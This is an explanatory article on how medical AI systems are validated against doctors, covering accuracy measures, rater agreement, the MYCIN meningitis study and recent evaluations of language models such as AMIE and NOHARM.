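# Validating medical AI systems against doctors: accuracy, completeness, consistency, bias and causes of failure

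## What it means to validate a medical AI system

A medical AI system is a computer program that does part of a clinician's work, such as suggesting a diagnosis, reading a scan or recommending a drug. Validating one means testing whether it does that work well enough for its intended use. Researchers usually run the program on patient cases and compare its output with answers they have reason to trust. In the better studies, they also give doctors the same cases.

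The oldest of these programs are expert systems, which reason from rules or disease profiles that specialists helped write. A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for serious infections. It used chains of if-then rules to decide whether a patient needed treatment, which organisms were likely and which drugs would work against them. Anyone can read the rules in such a program.

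Developers build an image classifier by training a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) on labelled images, rather than by writing rules. Training adjusts the values until the output fits the labels. The finished program turns a new X-ray or skin photograph into a score for a disease. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 radiology tools, nearly 80% of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised.

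A language model, which learns from large amounts of text, is the hardest of the three to mark because it answers in free text. According to the survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers can match the output against fixed answers, ask people (usually physicians) to judge it, or have another language model judge it.

### The reference standard

All of these tests need a reference standard, often called a gold standard, which is the answer that counts as correct. Some medical tasks have a good one. For example, researchers can check whether a blood test detects liver disease by comparing its results with liver biopsies from the same patients.

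For a program that gives advice, the correct answer is harder to define. *The Problem of Evaluation*, the MYCIN team's 1984 review of a decade of evaluations, distinguishes two definitions. The correct answer can be whatever eventually turns out to be true of the patient, or what a human expert calls correct after seeing the same information as the program. The team chose the second, so they counted MYCIN as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if the experts turned out to be wrong. Suppose the program recommends drugs against four plausible bacteria, and the laboratory then grows a fifth, rare one that no specialist expected. It is hard to say in what sense the advice was wrong. The patient's recovery is also weak evidence, since people with severe infections sometimes die under the best treatment and sometimes improve on the wrong antibiotic.

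Sometimes doctors' opinions are the only standard available for validating a system. *The evaluation of an expert system for the analysis of umbilical cord blood* (Garibaldi, Westgate and Ifeachor, 1999) tested a program that interprets the acidity and gases of a newborn's cord blood, which show whether the baby went short of oxygen during labour. No technique of the time could establish whether brain damage had happened during labour or at some other point, so the program could only be judged against the opinions of respected clinicians.

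Doctors' judgments are an inconsistent standard. In the MYCIN team's last study, two specialists disagreed on average about four in ten of the treatments they judged. And if one expert's answers serve as the key, a program can never score higher than that expert, because every difference counts as an error. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) describes a program for selecting personnel whose "errors" included several cases where the human expert had missed or misread something and the program had not.

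### The human baseline

If specialists approve of 75% of a program's recommendations, we can't judge the program without knowing how often they approve of doctors' recommendations. The MYCIN team twice got roughly this score and was disappointed, because they had wanted 90% before any clinical use. They then had specialists rate doctors' recommendations in the same way, and Stanford's own infectious-disease faculty scored 70 to 80% at best. In *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, Chandrasekaran (1983) used the term "superhuman human" fallacy for the mistake of expecting a program to achieve what no actual doctor does.

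The remedy is a human baseline, meaning clinicians' measured performance on the same cases, scored in the same way as the system's. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) tested language models on 60 real outpatient cases and gave each case to six physicians. The physicians filled in the same answer form as the models and could not see the models' answers or one another's.

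The result of a comparison depends on which clinicians take part. A program may beat medical students and still fall well short of specialists, and whether that is good enough depends on the job. O'Keefe and O'Leary also considered having the program sit a professional examination, a shortcut that has since become popular for testing language models. They dismissed it because such exams test breadth and set a minimum for entering a profession rather than measuring expertise within it.

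Many developers leave out the human baseline. Outside medicine, *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for models that handle images and text together. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit for the human participants. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, partly blame the field's lack of an agreed method for measuring human performance.

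### Accuracy, completeness, consistency, bias and causes of failure

Accuracy is how closely a system's output matches the reference standard. Most studies measure little else, and the term can refer to several quite different numbers.

Completeness means different things for a rule base and for an answer. A rule base is complete when it has a rule for every situation in its scope. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* defines the opposite, a deficient rule base, as one where the program should reach a conclusion for some possible input but doesn't. An answer is complete when it leaves out nothing that the patient's care needs. A reply to someone with crushing chest pain could be correct in every sentence and still omit the advice to call an ambulance.

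Consistency can also describe either a rule base or a system's output. A rule base is consistent when no realistic input leads to contradictory conclusions, such as that a patient must have a drug and must not have it. Output is consistent when the system gives the same answer each time it sees the same case. A fixed set of rules normally does this, but a language model may not, because it often picks its words partly at random. Anyone who wants to reproduce a result therefore needs to know the test conditions. The traditional Chinese medicine study recorded each model's version, access date, settings and number of repeated runs.

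According to Preece, whether a rule base contradicts itself has a yes-or-no answer, but whether a program performs "acceptably" on a set of cases is open to interpretation. O'Keefe and O'Leary call the first kind of check verification, or "building the system right", and reserve validation for "building the right system". A set of rules may be free of contradictions and still be medically wrong throughout.

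Bias is the most confusing of the five terms because it refers to two unrelated problems. The first, study bias, is a design flaw that systematically shifts results in one direction. The doctors in MYCIN's early evaluations knew they were judging a computer, and they seem to have judged it more harshly than they would have judged a colleague. The usual remedy is blinding, which means hiding the source of each recommendation from the raters. Study bias can also favor a program, for example when its developers write the test cases and unintentionally make up ones that suit it.

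Group bias is worse performance, or worse recommendations, for some groups of patients than for others. It is a fault in the system rather than the study, and an average can conceal it. For example, a classifier that finds 90% of skin cancers in 1,000 patients might find 95% of those in the 800 patients with light skin but only 70% of those in the other 200. Researchers who bias their study by testing only light-skinned patients will not see this gap.

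The last property, causes of failure, concerns why a system went wrong. Chandrasekaran argued for examining a program's intermediate conclusions as well as its final answer, since a program can reach the right diagnosis by bad reasoning and then fail on the next case. In an expert system an investigator can trace the rules, though O'Keefe and O'Leary thought that failures come more often from missing rules, or from rules that interact in unforeseen ways, than from a single faulty rule. An image classifier has no such rules to trace. The fault may also lie outside the program, in a badly taken image or in the reference standard.

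### Measuring accuracy

A program that assesses whether a patient has a disease can be right in two ways and wrong in two. For example, a program with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% might assess 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have the disease.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 45 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 140 |
| Program clears | 5 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 860 |
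| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program clears. The predictive values run the other way, from the program's output to the patient's condition:

- Sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 45/50 = 90%
- Specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives) = 855/950 = 90%
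- Positive predictive value = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 45/140 = 32%
- Negative predictive value = true negatives / (true negatives + false negatives) = 855/860 = 99.4%

About two in three alarms are false, even though the program correctly classifies 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people. Healthy people outnumber sick people nineteen to one, so the 10% of healthy people it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of sick people it correctly flags.

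If half of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the same program would raise 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, and its positive predictive value would rise to 90%. Researchers often build test sets with about that mix because diseased cases are otherwise scarce. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* warns against calculating a predictive value directly from such a set. Sensitivity and specificity apply more reliably to other populations. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes, though it notes that study design and the choice of population can shift them somewhat.

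Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 90% in this example. A program that called all 1,000 patients healthy would be 95% accurate but would find none of the sick ones. O'Keefe and O'Leary made the same point about bankruptcy. In any year, about 95 to 98% of US firms do not go bankrupt, so a program could classify 95% of firms correctly without identifying any that did.

Whether a predictive value of 32% is bad depends on what follows an alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend more extensive surgery once that probability reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. By that standard, a predictive value of 32%, or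 about two false alarms per true one, is well within the limit. For a different disease and a more dangerous treatment, two false alarms per true one might be far too many.

ADNEX outputs a probability, as many image classifiers do, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it raises an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that the system scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a study of 894 women.

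The AUC depends only on the order in which the system ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery. Such a change would destroy the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated system gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the disease. The crudest check of calibration compares the number of patients who have the disease with the sum of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues argue that even a good AUC and good calibration together do not establish that doctors should use a model, because neither measure accounts for the harm that each kind of error does.

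All these figures also depend on where the patients came from. Internal validation tests a system on patients from the same population that supplied its development data, for instance a portion set aside beforehand. External validation tests the finished system on patients from a different place or period. ADNEX's developers used data on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012. The AUC of 0.91 is an external result because it comes from women who entered a later study between 2015 and 2019.

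### Agreement between raters

Where the reference standard is expert opinion, or where doctors grade free-text answers, readers of a study also need to know how far the raters agreed. The bare percentage is too generous, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

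A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance. The chance term comes from how often each rater uses each category. Here is an invented case in which two doctors judge whether 100 answers from a language model are safe:

| | Doctor B: safe | Doctor B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: safe | 88 | 6 | 94 |
| Doctor A: unsafe | 5 | 1 | 6 |
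| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The doctors agree on 89 of the 100 answers. Doctor A calls 94% of the answers safe and doctor B 93%, so by chance alone they would both say "safe" 0.94 × 0.93 = 87.4% of the time and both say "unsafe" 0.06 × 0.07 = 0.4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 87.8%, and kappa is (0.890 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.10. If the doctors had the same eleven disagreements but agreed on 45 safe answers and 44 unsafe ones, observed agreement would still be 89%, but kappa would rise to 0.78.

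The same effect appears in real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, examined the ratings of two veterinary specialists who had judged from the eyes of 60 dogs whether the animals were fit for breeding. For the left eyes, the specialists agreed in 53 cases (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were "yes". When the researchers rebalanced the categories without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that the effect can happen because one outcome really is much more common or because one of the raters tends to choose it.

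A low kappa can still reflect real disagreement. In the invented example, one or both doctors called twelve answers unsafe, but they agreed on only one of the twelve. If the purpose is to catch unsafe answers, the 89% agreement is the misleading figure. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each category alongside kappa. In their left-eye data, agreement was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no".

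## The MYCIN studies: blinded rating by outside specialists

MYCIN's developers formally evaluated the program three times in the 1970s, each time using specialists' opinions as the reference standard. They designed each new evaluation to fix faults found in the previous one.

### The two bacteraemia evaluations

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteraemia (bacteria in the bloodstream) through MYCIN, revising its rules whenever a problem appeared. The physicians in the group were increasingly impressed, but nobody wanted to rely on anecdotes as evidence for the program, so Edward Shortliffe, who was writing a doctoral dissertation on MYCIN, designed an experiment with 15 cases. Five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious-disease division each ran the first case through the program. For the other 14, they read printouts of its questions and advice. At several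 points in each printout they had to judge one step, such as whether the patient needed treatment or whether the drugs would cover the likely organisms.

MYCIN's approval rating was just under 75%. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists the difficulties the team found. The reviewers said a printout didn't give them a good sense of the patient, and some complained about how long the 15 cases took. Critics objected that all five reviewers worked at Stanford, where the team had built the program. Prescribing habits and the drug resistance of bacteria vary by region, so advice that Stanford doctors approve of might not suit a hospital elsewhere.

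In the mid-1970s the team ran another 15-case study with ten reviewers, five of them from outside Stanford. It paid the reviewers a small fee and replaced the printouts with copies of the patients' charts up to the treatment decision. The reviewers still knew that they were judging a computer. One wrote that the program lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and that a doctor would have to see such a patient to judge. That objection applies to anyone who gives advice from a chart, but here it was raised only against the program. The forms were still long, and some reviewers kept them for more than a year.

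The team had improved MYCIN's rules considerably since the first study, but approval was again about 75%. Their target was for a majority of experts to approve in 90% of cases. Because the reviewers had not rated any doctors, neither study could show whether the program was too weak or the target too high.

### The design of the meningitis study

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the third evaluation, which switched to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism.

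A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules on meningitis picked ten patients from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with one to three viral cases and at least one tuberculous, one fungal and one bacterial case. In six of the ten, a smear of the patient's spinal fluid had shown no organisms, so a prescriber had to rely on the clinical picture.

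The team then prepared a summary of each case, with the history, the examination, the laboratory data and the course of the illness up to the start of treatment. They ran MYCIN on these summaries alone, without changing the program. Eight people at Stanford who had no connection with the project wrote prescriptions from the same summaries. Five were faculty specialists in infectious diseases, and the others were a research fellow in that field, a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) and a medical student. They could use any reference book and had no time limit. The treatment the patient's own doctors had given was the tenth prescription for each case.

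Eight specialists at other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, rated the prescriptions. Each received the ten case summaries and, for every case, ten prescriptions in random order and a uniform format. The specialists first gave their own choice of drugs, then classed each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The team counted the first two categories as approval. The specialists made 800 judgments in total.

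The specialists did not know who had written which prescription, or even that a computer had written any of them. The design also gave the team a human baseline.

The new forms were much shorter, and the evaluation took less than half as long as the previous one. To save that time, the team dropped the questions about intermediate steps. A "not acceptable" rating therefore does not show whether MYCIN suspected the wrong organism or chose the wrong drug for the right one. Chandrasekaran later wanted evaluators to collect this kind of information.

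### What the specialists approved

| Prescriber | Favourable ratings (of 80) | Cases with majority approval (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Patient's own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
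| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest share of favourable ratings, 65%, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members. At least five of the eight specialists approved of its prescription in seven cases, while the faculty averaged 4.4 such cases. The faculty were a strong comparison group, since three of them met the publication requirement that the team set for its outside raters. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives the faculty's best score as 70 to 80%, but none of them scored above 62.5% in the published table.

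MYCIN did not score higher when the rating was blinded. Most raters approved of its advice in about 75% of cases in the unblinded bacteraemia study and 70% in the blinded meningitis study. The comparison is loose because the disease, raters and forms also differed. Still, the scores don't suggest that prejudice had lowered MYCIN's rating by much, and the evidence for prejudice comes from the reviewers' comments.

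MYCIN failed to win majority approval in three cases, and in all three it had prescribed penicillin alone. The first patient had meningococcal meningitis. Four specialists had chosen penicillin themselves, but the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory identified the organism, and rejected MYCIN's choice. The tie counted as a failure. The second patient had a group B streptococcus, for which most specialists started with ampicillin and gentamicin. The third had *Listeria*, and most specialists used two drugs there too.

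All three seem to reflect the same difference in policy. MYCIN prescribed narrowly, while many of the specialists preferred broader cover until the organism was known. Yu and colleagues considered narrow prescribing a strength because extra drugs have toxic effects and can lead to further infections. They acknowledged, though, that a doctor can stop an unnecessary drug a few days later. In meningitis, a missed organism may kill the patient before the treatment can be corrected. The ratings show that the specialists disagreed with the policy, but not who was right.

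### The check against the pathogen

The team could also check the prescriptions without relying on opinion, because the laboratory eventually identified what had infected each patient. MYCIN's prescriptions would all have worked against the infection, while the other prescribers had seven failures between them. Five were in a single case of tuberculous meningitis, for which prescribers chose drugs that do not work against tuberculosis or gave none. The other two were a case of meningococcal meningitis left untreated and a fungal infection treated with too little of one drug.

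The prescribers rank quite differently on this check. Faculty member 5, whose prescriptions the specialists mostly rejected, never missed a pathogen, while the top-rated faculty member missed one. The patients' own doctors also missed none, but usually because they prescribed several broad-spectrum drugs at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those a single drug or none would have been enough. A prescriber can do well on this check by overprescribing, so the team was right not to rely on it alone.

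Missing no pathogens in ten cases is also weak evidence of safety. A program that missed the pathogen in a quarter of all cases would have about a 6% chance of missing none in ten. And at least one of these ten cases was viral, so it probably had no treatable pathogen to miss.

### Disagreement among the specialists

Later in 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reexamined the 800 judgments to see how reliable they were. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports his findings.

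He began with judgments that contradicted each other. In 15 instances, a specialist who had just recommended a prescription rejected an identical one. In another 22, a specialist gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. These 37 judgments were 4.6% of the total. The likely cause was a flaw in the form. The team had asked the specialists to judge the choice of drugs and ignore the doses, but had printed the doses as well because they wanted a separate opinion on them. Some specialists apparently marked down a prescription for its dose.

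Disagreement between specialists was a far bigger problem. Letsinger counted a prescription as decided if at least six of the eight specialists gave the same verdict, and 53 of the 100 prescriptions were undecided. Eight people tossing coins would have left about 71 undecided, so the specialists did better than chance, but not by much. On average, two specialists agreed on about 59.1% of the prescriptions. They approved of 53.5% of what they saw, so they would agree about 0.535² + 0.465², or 50.2%, of the time by chance. That gives a kappa of roughly (0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or 0.18.

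Letsinger looked for a pattern in the disagreement that the team could correct for. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly over cases and prescribers, so setting aside a few of either would not have removed most of it. Adjusting the scores for stricter specialists would not have helped much either, because specialists with similar approval rates agreed with each other hardly more often than specialists with different ones (the rank correlation was 0.04). There were faint signs of two schools of thought, but they were too weak to explain much of the disagreement.

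Disagreement of this kind limits the differences the study could detect. If specialists rated prescriptions by tossing a coin, every prescriber would get about 40 favourable ratings out of 80, regardless of the quality of their prescriptions. The meningitis scores vary more than that, with the student clearly at the bottom. But noisy ratings still narrow the gap in scores between good and mediocre prescribers, which may partly explain why MYCIN scored close to the faculty.

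It also limits how high scores can go. To estimate that limit, Letsinger treated the specialists as if they had been prescribers. Of the 80 treatments they had recommended, 71 matched something on the list, so the other specialists had already rated them unknowingly. On this measure the specialists averaged 69.9%. Half of them beat the best of the original ten prescribers, and the rest ranked between first and eighth place. It made little sense to demand 90% from a program when leading authorities on meningitis approved of one another's choices only about 70% of the time.

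The 70% may be too high. The form asked for the specialist's own choice on the first page and showed the ten prescriptions overleaf, but nothing stopped specialists from turning the page before writing. Those who did might have remembered a drug they would otherwise have overlooked, or dropped an idea that nobody else shared. The Stanford prescribers had no such help, which may partly explain why they scored lower than their peers elsewhere. The calculation also left out the nine recommendations that matched nothing on the list, which would raise the average further if unusual choices tend to be unpopular.

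The ceiling on one specialist's score may not apply to a program. Suppose half the raters would give drug A and half drug B, and each half rejects the other's choice, but everyone would tolerate drug C. About half the raters would then approve of each rater's own choice, but all of them would approve of a program that picked C. A developer could therefore raise a program's score by having it pick the treatments that the fewest raters would reject, without making the treatment any better for patients.

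Disagreement among physicians also limits evaluations of language models. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer to a health question met a stated criterion. For most answers, two physicians judged each criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This is much lower than the 41% in the MYCIN study, but the physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so they would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at a little under 0.4.

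Here too, differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers hardly changed the rate of disagreement. Replacing a few harsh or lenient raters would therefore not increase agreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of a split more than doubled when a question was ambiguous or lacked context, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller case descriptions might therefore help somewhat, as the MYCIN reviewers who could not get a feel for their patients would have expected. However, ambiguity and missing context explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

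### How much ten cases can support

Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN compared favourably with Stanford's specialists. They named the small number of cases as the main limitation, and it is a serious one.

MYCIN received majority approval in seven of the ten cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93% for its true rate. If the true rate were 35%, a program would receive majority approval in seven or more of ten cases about once in forty tries. If it were 93%, a result of seven or fewer would be equally rare. The interval includes both the faculty's average of 44% and the 90% target that the team had given up as unrealistic. Even this wide interval assumes that the ten cases were a random sample of some larger group, but a physician had picked them for difficulty and variety.

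The 80 individual ratings are not independent, because MYCIN made only ten decisions. When it prescribed penicillin for the patient with *Listeria*, eight specialists rated that one choice, and a program with a slightly different rule might have gained or lost several ratings at once. If the ratings were independent, 52 out of 80 would give an interval of about 55% to 75%. The usual correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per case and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same prescription. With m = 8, and the kappa of 0.18 as a rough value for ρ, the divisor is about 2.25. The 80 ratings are then equivalent to about 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 49% to 81%.

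MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80. Raters' self-contradictory judgments alone averaged almost four per prescriber, so the order of the top few places means very little. Letsinger found that the ten prescriptions for a case included only 4.2 different therapies on average. Two prescribers' scores can differ only where their therapies differ or where a rater was inconsistent.

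The team did report a significant difference among the ten prescribers (F = 3.29, p < 0.01). They used an F test, which compares the differences between prescribers with the scatter within each prescriber's scores. The test has 9 and 70 degrees of freedom, so it used 80 numbers, one for each pairing of a prescriber with a specialist. It therefore allows for the chance that eight other specialists would have rated differently, but not for the chance that ten other patients would have produced a different ranking.

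A significant F test also does not show that MYCIN beat any particular prescriber. Yu and colleagues planned to compare individual prescribers with Tukey's test, which allows for the large number of possible pairs, but they report no such comparison between MYCIN and a faculty member. Calculating from the published scores and the F value shows that two prescribers had to differ by about 22 ratings to pass that test at the 5% level. By the test they planned, MYCIN significantly outscored only the medical student, whom it led by 28. It led the lowest-scoring faculty member by 18 and the resident by 16.

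The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that on ten hard cases described on paper, specialists who did not know a computer was involved found MYCIN's choice of drugs about as acceptable as that of infectious-disease faculty. The result does not seem to depend on fine details of the program, since its decisions on these cases barely changed when the team varied the numerical weights on its rules. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept its advice and whether patients would benefit. A structured test of decisions was only the fourth of the nine stages the team set out for developing such a program, and MYCIN never went into routine clinical use.

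The team kept the number of cases low to limit the specialists' work, since each had to study ten complicated patients and rate 100 prescriptions. The same number of ratings could have covered 40 patients, with two specialists per patient instead of eight. By the formula above, MYCIN's 80 ratings would then have been worth about 68 independent ones instead of 36. However, every prescriber would have had to work through 40 cases, and two raters who disagree cannot form a majority. HealthBench has roughly this layout, with a median of two physicians per judgment across 29,511 cases.

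## Ratings of language-model answers by doctors and by other models

MYCIN's raters had to judge only a choice of drugs. A language model may answer the same case with several paragraphs on the likely diagnosis, further tests, treatment, warning signs and follow-up. Two doctors who agree about the drug can still disagree about the rest of the answer.

The quickest way to grade a language model's answers is by overall preference, where a doctor reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This produces a ranking, but the better answer may still be dangerous. Doctors can also score each answer on separate dimensions, such as accuracy and completeness, which shows where it is weak. The most laborious method uses a rubric that lists what an answer to each case must contain and, often, what it must not. Specialists make the difficult judgments when they write the rubric. Grading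 then mostly involves checking whether each item appears in the answer, which a second language model can do.

### AMIE against primary care physicians

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language-model system that talks to patients by text chat and plans their care. One part replies within seconds. A second part takes up to a minute to find relevant clinical guidelines, write four draft plans and merge them into one.

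*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE, a conversational AI system, with 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India on 100 invented cases. An actor played each patient twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each case ran over three visits, with new symptoms and test results along the way. AMIE and the physicians could consult the same 627 guideline documents, and after each visit they filled in a form with their diagnoses and plan. Three specialists then rated the transcripts and forms for each case without knowing whether they came from AMIE or a physician, a form of blinding also used in MYCIN's last evaluation. The study used the median of the three ratings.

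| Share of cases with a favourable rating | Visit 1: AMIE / physicians | Visit 2: AMIE / physicians | Visit 3: AMIE / physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Recommended treatments appropriate | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but their size depends on who does the rating. The study's preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), reported that a group of ten specialists found 88% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 74% of the physicians'. With three ratings per case, the gap grew from 14 points to 23.

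The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* quotes Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, who argued that many of AMIE's advantages lay in "precision and completeness of plans" rather than "clear differences in clinical correctness". The ratings partly support this. At the first visit, AMIE's widest lead in the table, 34 points, was for precision, meaning it named the drug, dose and duration instead of writing "prescribe an antibiotic". A physician who leaves the dose off a study form may still know it, and in a clinic the ordering software would often fill it in. The physicians were also about as good as AMIE at avoiding inappropriate tests (90% against 88% at the third visit).

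Precision probably doesn't explain all of AMIE's lead, since the specialists also rated its treatments appropriate more often, by 21 to 28 points. However, they may have marked some treatments inappropriate for being vague, and the separate scores can't rule that out. The test also suited a system built around guidelines, because the scenarios had definite answers drawn from British guidance, which the physicians may not have used in their daily work. Text chat is also an unusual way for a doctor to see a patient.

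AMIE's lead over physicians did not appear in a study with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients chatted with AMIE before an appointment at a primary care clinic. ReachMD reports that blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the physicians' in appropriateness or safety, but rated the physicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. This fits Jacko's reading, because a more complete plan usually includes more tests and referrals.

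The version of AMIE in the simulated study also ran on an old language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Liévin and colleagues tested how much AMIE's architecture contributed by adding it to different models. It substantially improved history-taking on Gemini 1.5 Flash but made little or no difference on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. These tests used simulated conversations and automatic grading, so they are weaker evidence than the specialists' ratings. The part of the architecture that retrieves guidelines was still useful when tested separately. On 600 multiple-choice questions about drugs, general models such as GPT-5 scored about as well as AMIE, although they were given the relevant drug label, while AMIE had to find it. The study is good evidence that a language-model system can write plans that specialists approve of, but it gives a hospital little reason to want AMIE's architecture today.

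### Counting omissions

Researchers need a list of what belongs in an answer before they can count what it leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built such lists for 100 cases, and they have since updated the study with models from 2026. The cases came from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect the patients. The team asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on every case, then merged the results into 4,249 possible actions, or about 42 per case.

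Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Recommending or leaving out an action rated in between is not an error. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians judged that it could do severe harm, by rating an omitted action 9 or a recommended action 1.

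The score then combines two fractions:

- Recall = weight of the appropriate actions in the answer / weight of all appropriate actions on the list
- Precision = weight of the appropriate actions in the answer / weight of all the answer's actions that match the list

Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24, and a partly covered action earns half credit. Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions, of which one is severe if omitted, two are moderate and four are mild. Their total weight is 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. An answer that omits only the severe action has a recall of 20/44, or 45%. A much shorter answer with only the severe action and one moderate one has a recall of 32/44, or 73%. If neither contains bad advice, both have a precision of 100%, and the study's main score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.63 for the long answer and 0.84 for the short one.

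Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Nearly all the systems had lower recall than precision, so their advice was more often incomplete than wrong. For comparison, the team scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing and found that it could do severe harm in 37% of cases.

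The share of omissions depends partly on how the team counted. Their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might arrange anyway. The list of actions was also long, because eight models had been asked to suggest everything they could. But dropping any one category of action, including counselling, did not change the ranking of systems much. An omission counted as severe only if three physicians had independently put the action at the top of the scale.

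Doctors also leave out appropriate actions. In a randomised part of the study, 101 general physicians each wrote plans for six cases, with and without AI help. Access to GPT-5.4 raised their scores, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. In the chat records, the model had often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out of the plan. The rubric scores can't show whether the physician overlooked a suggestion or considered and rejected it.

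### A blinded comparison on doctors' real questions

Most test questions are written for the test, but *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a commercial AI tool for clinicians. It compared OpenEvidence with three general models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In each comparison, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and said which was better on five dimensions. 149 US physicians made 1,156 comparisons.

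The main measure was the win difference, which is wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, including ties. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

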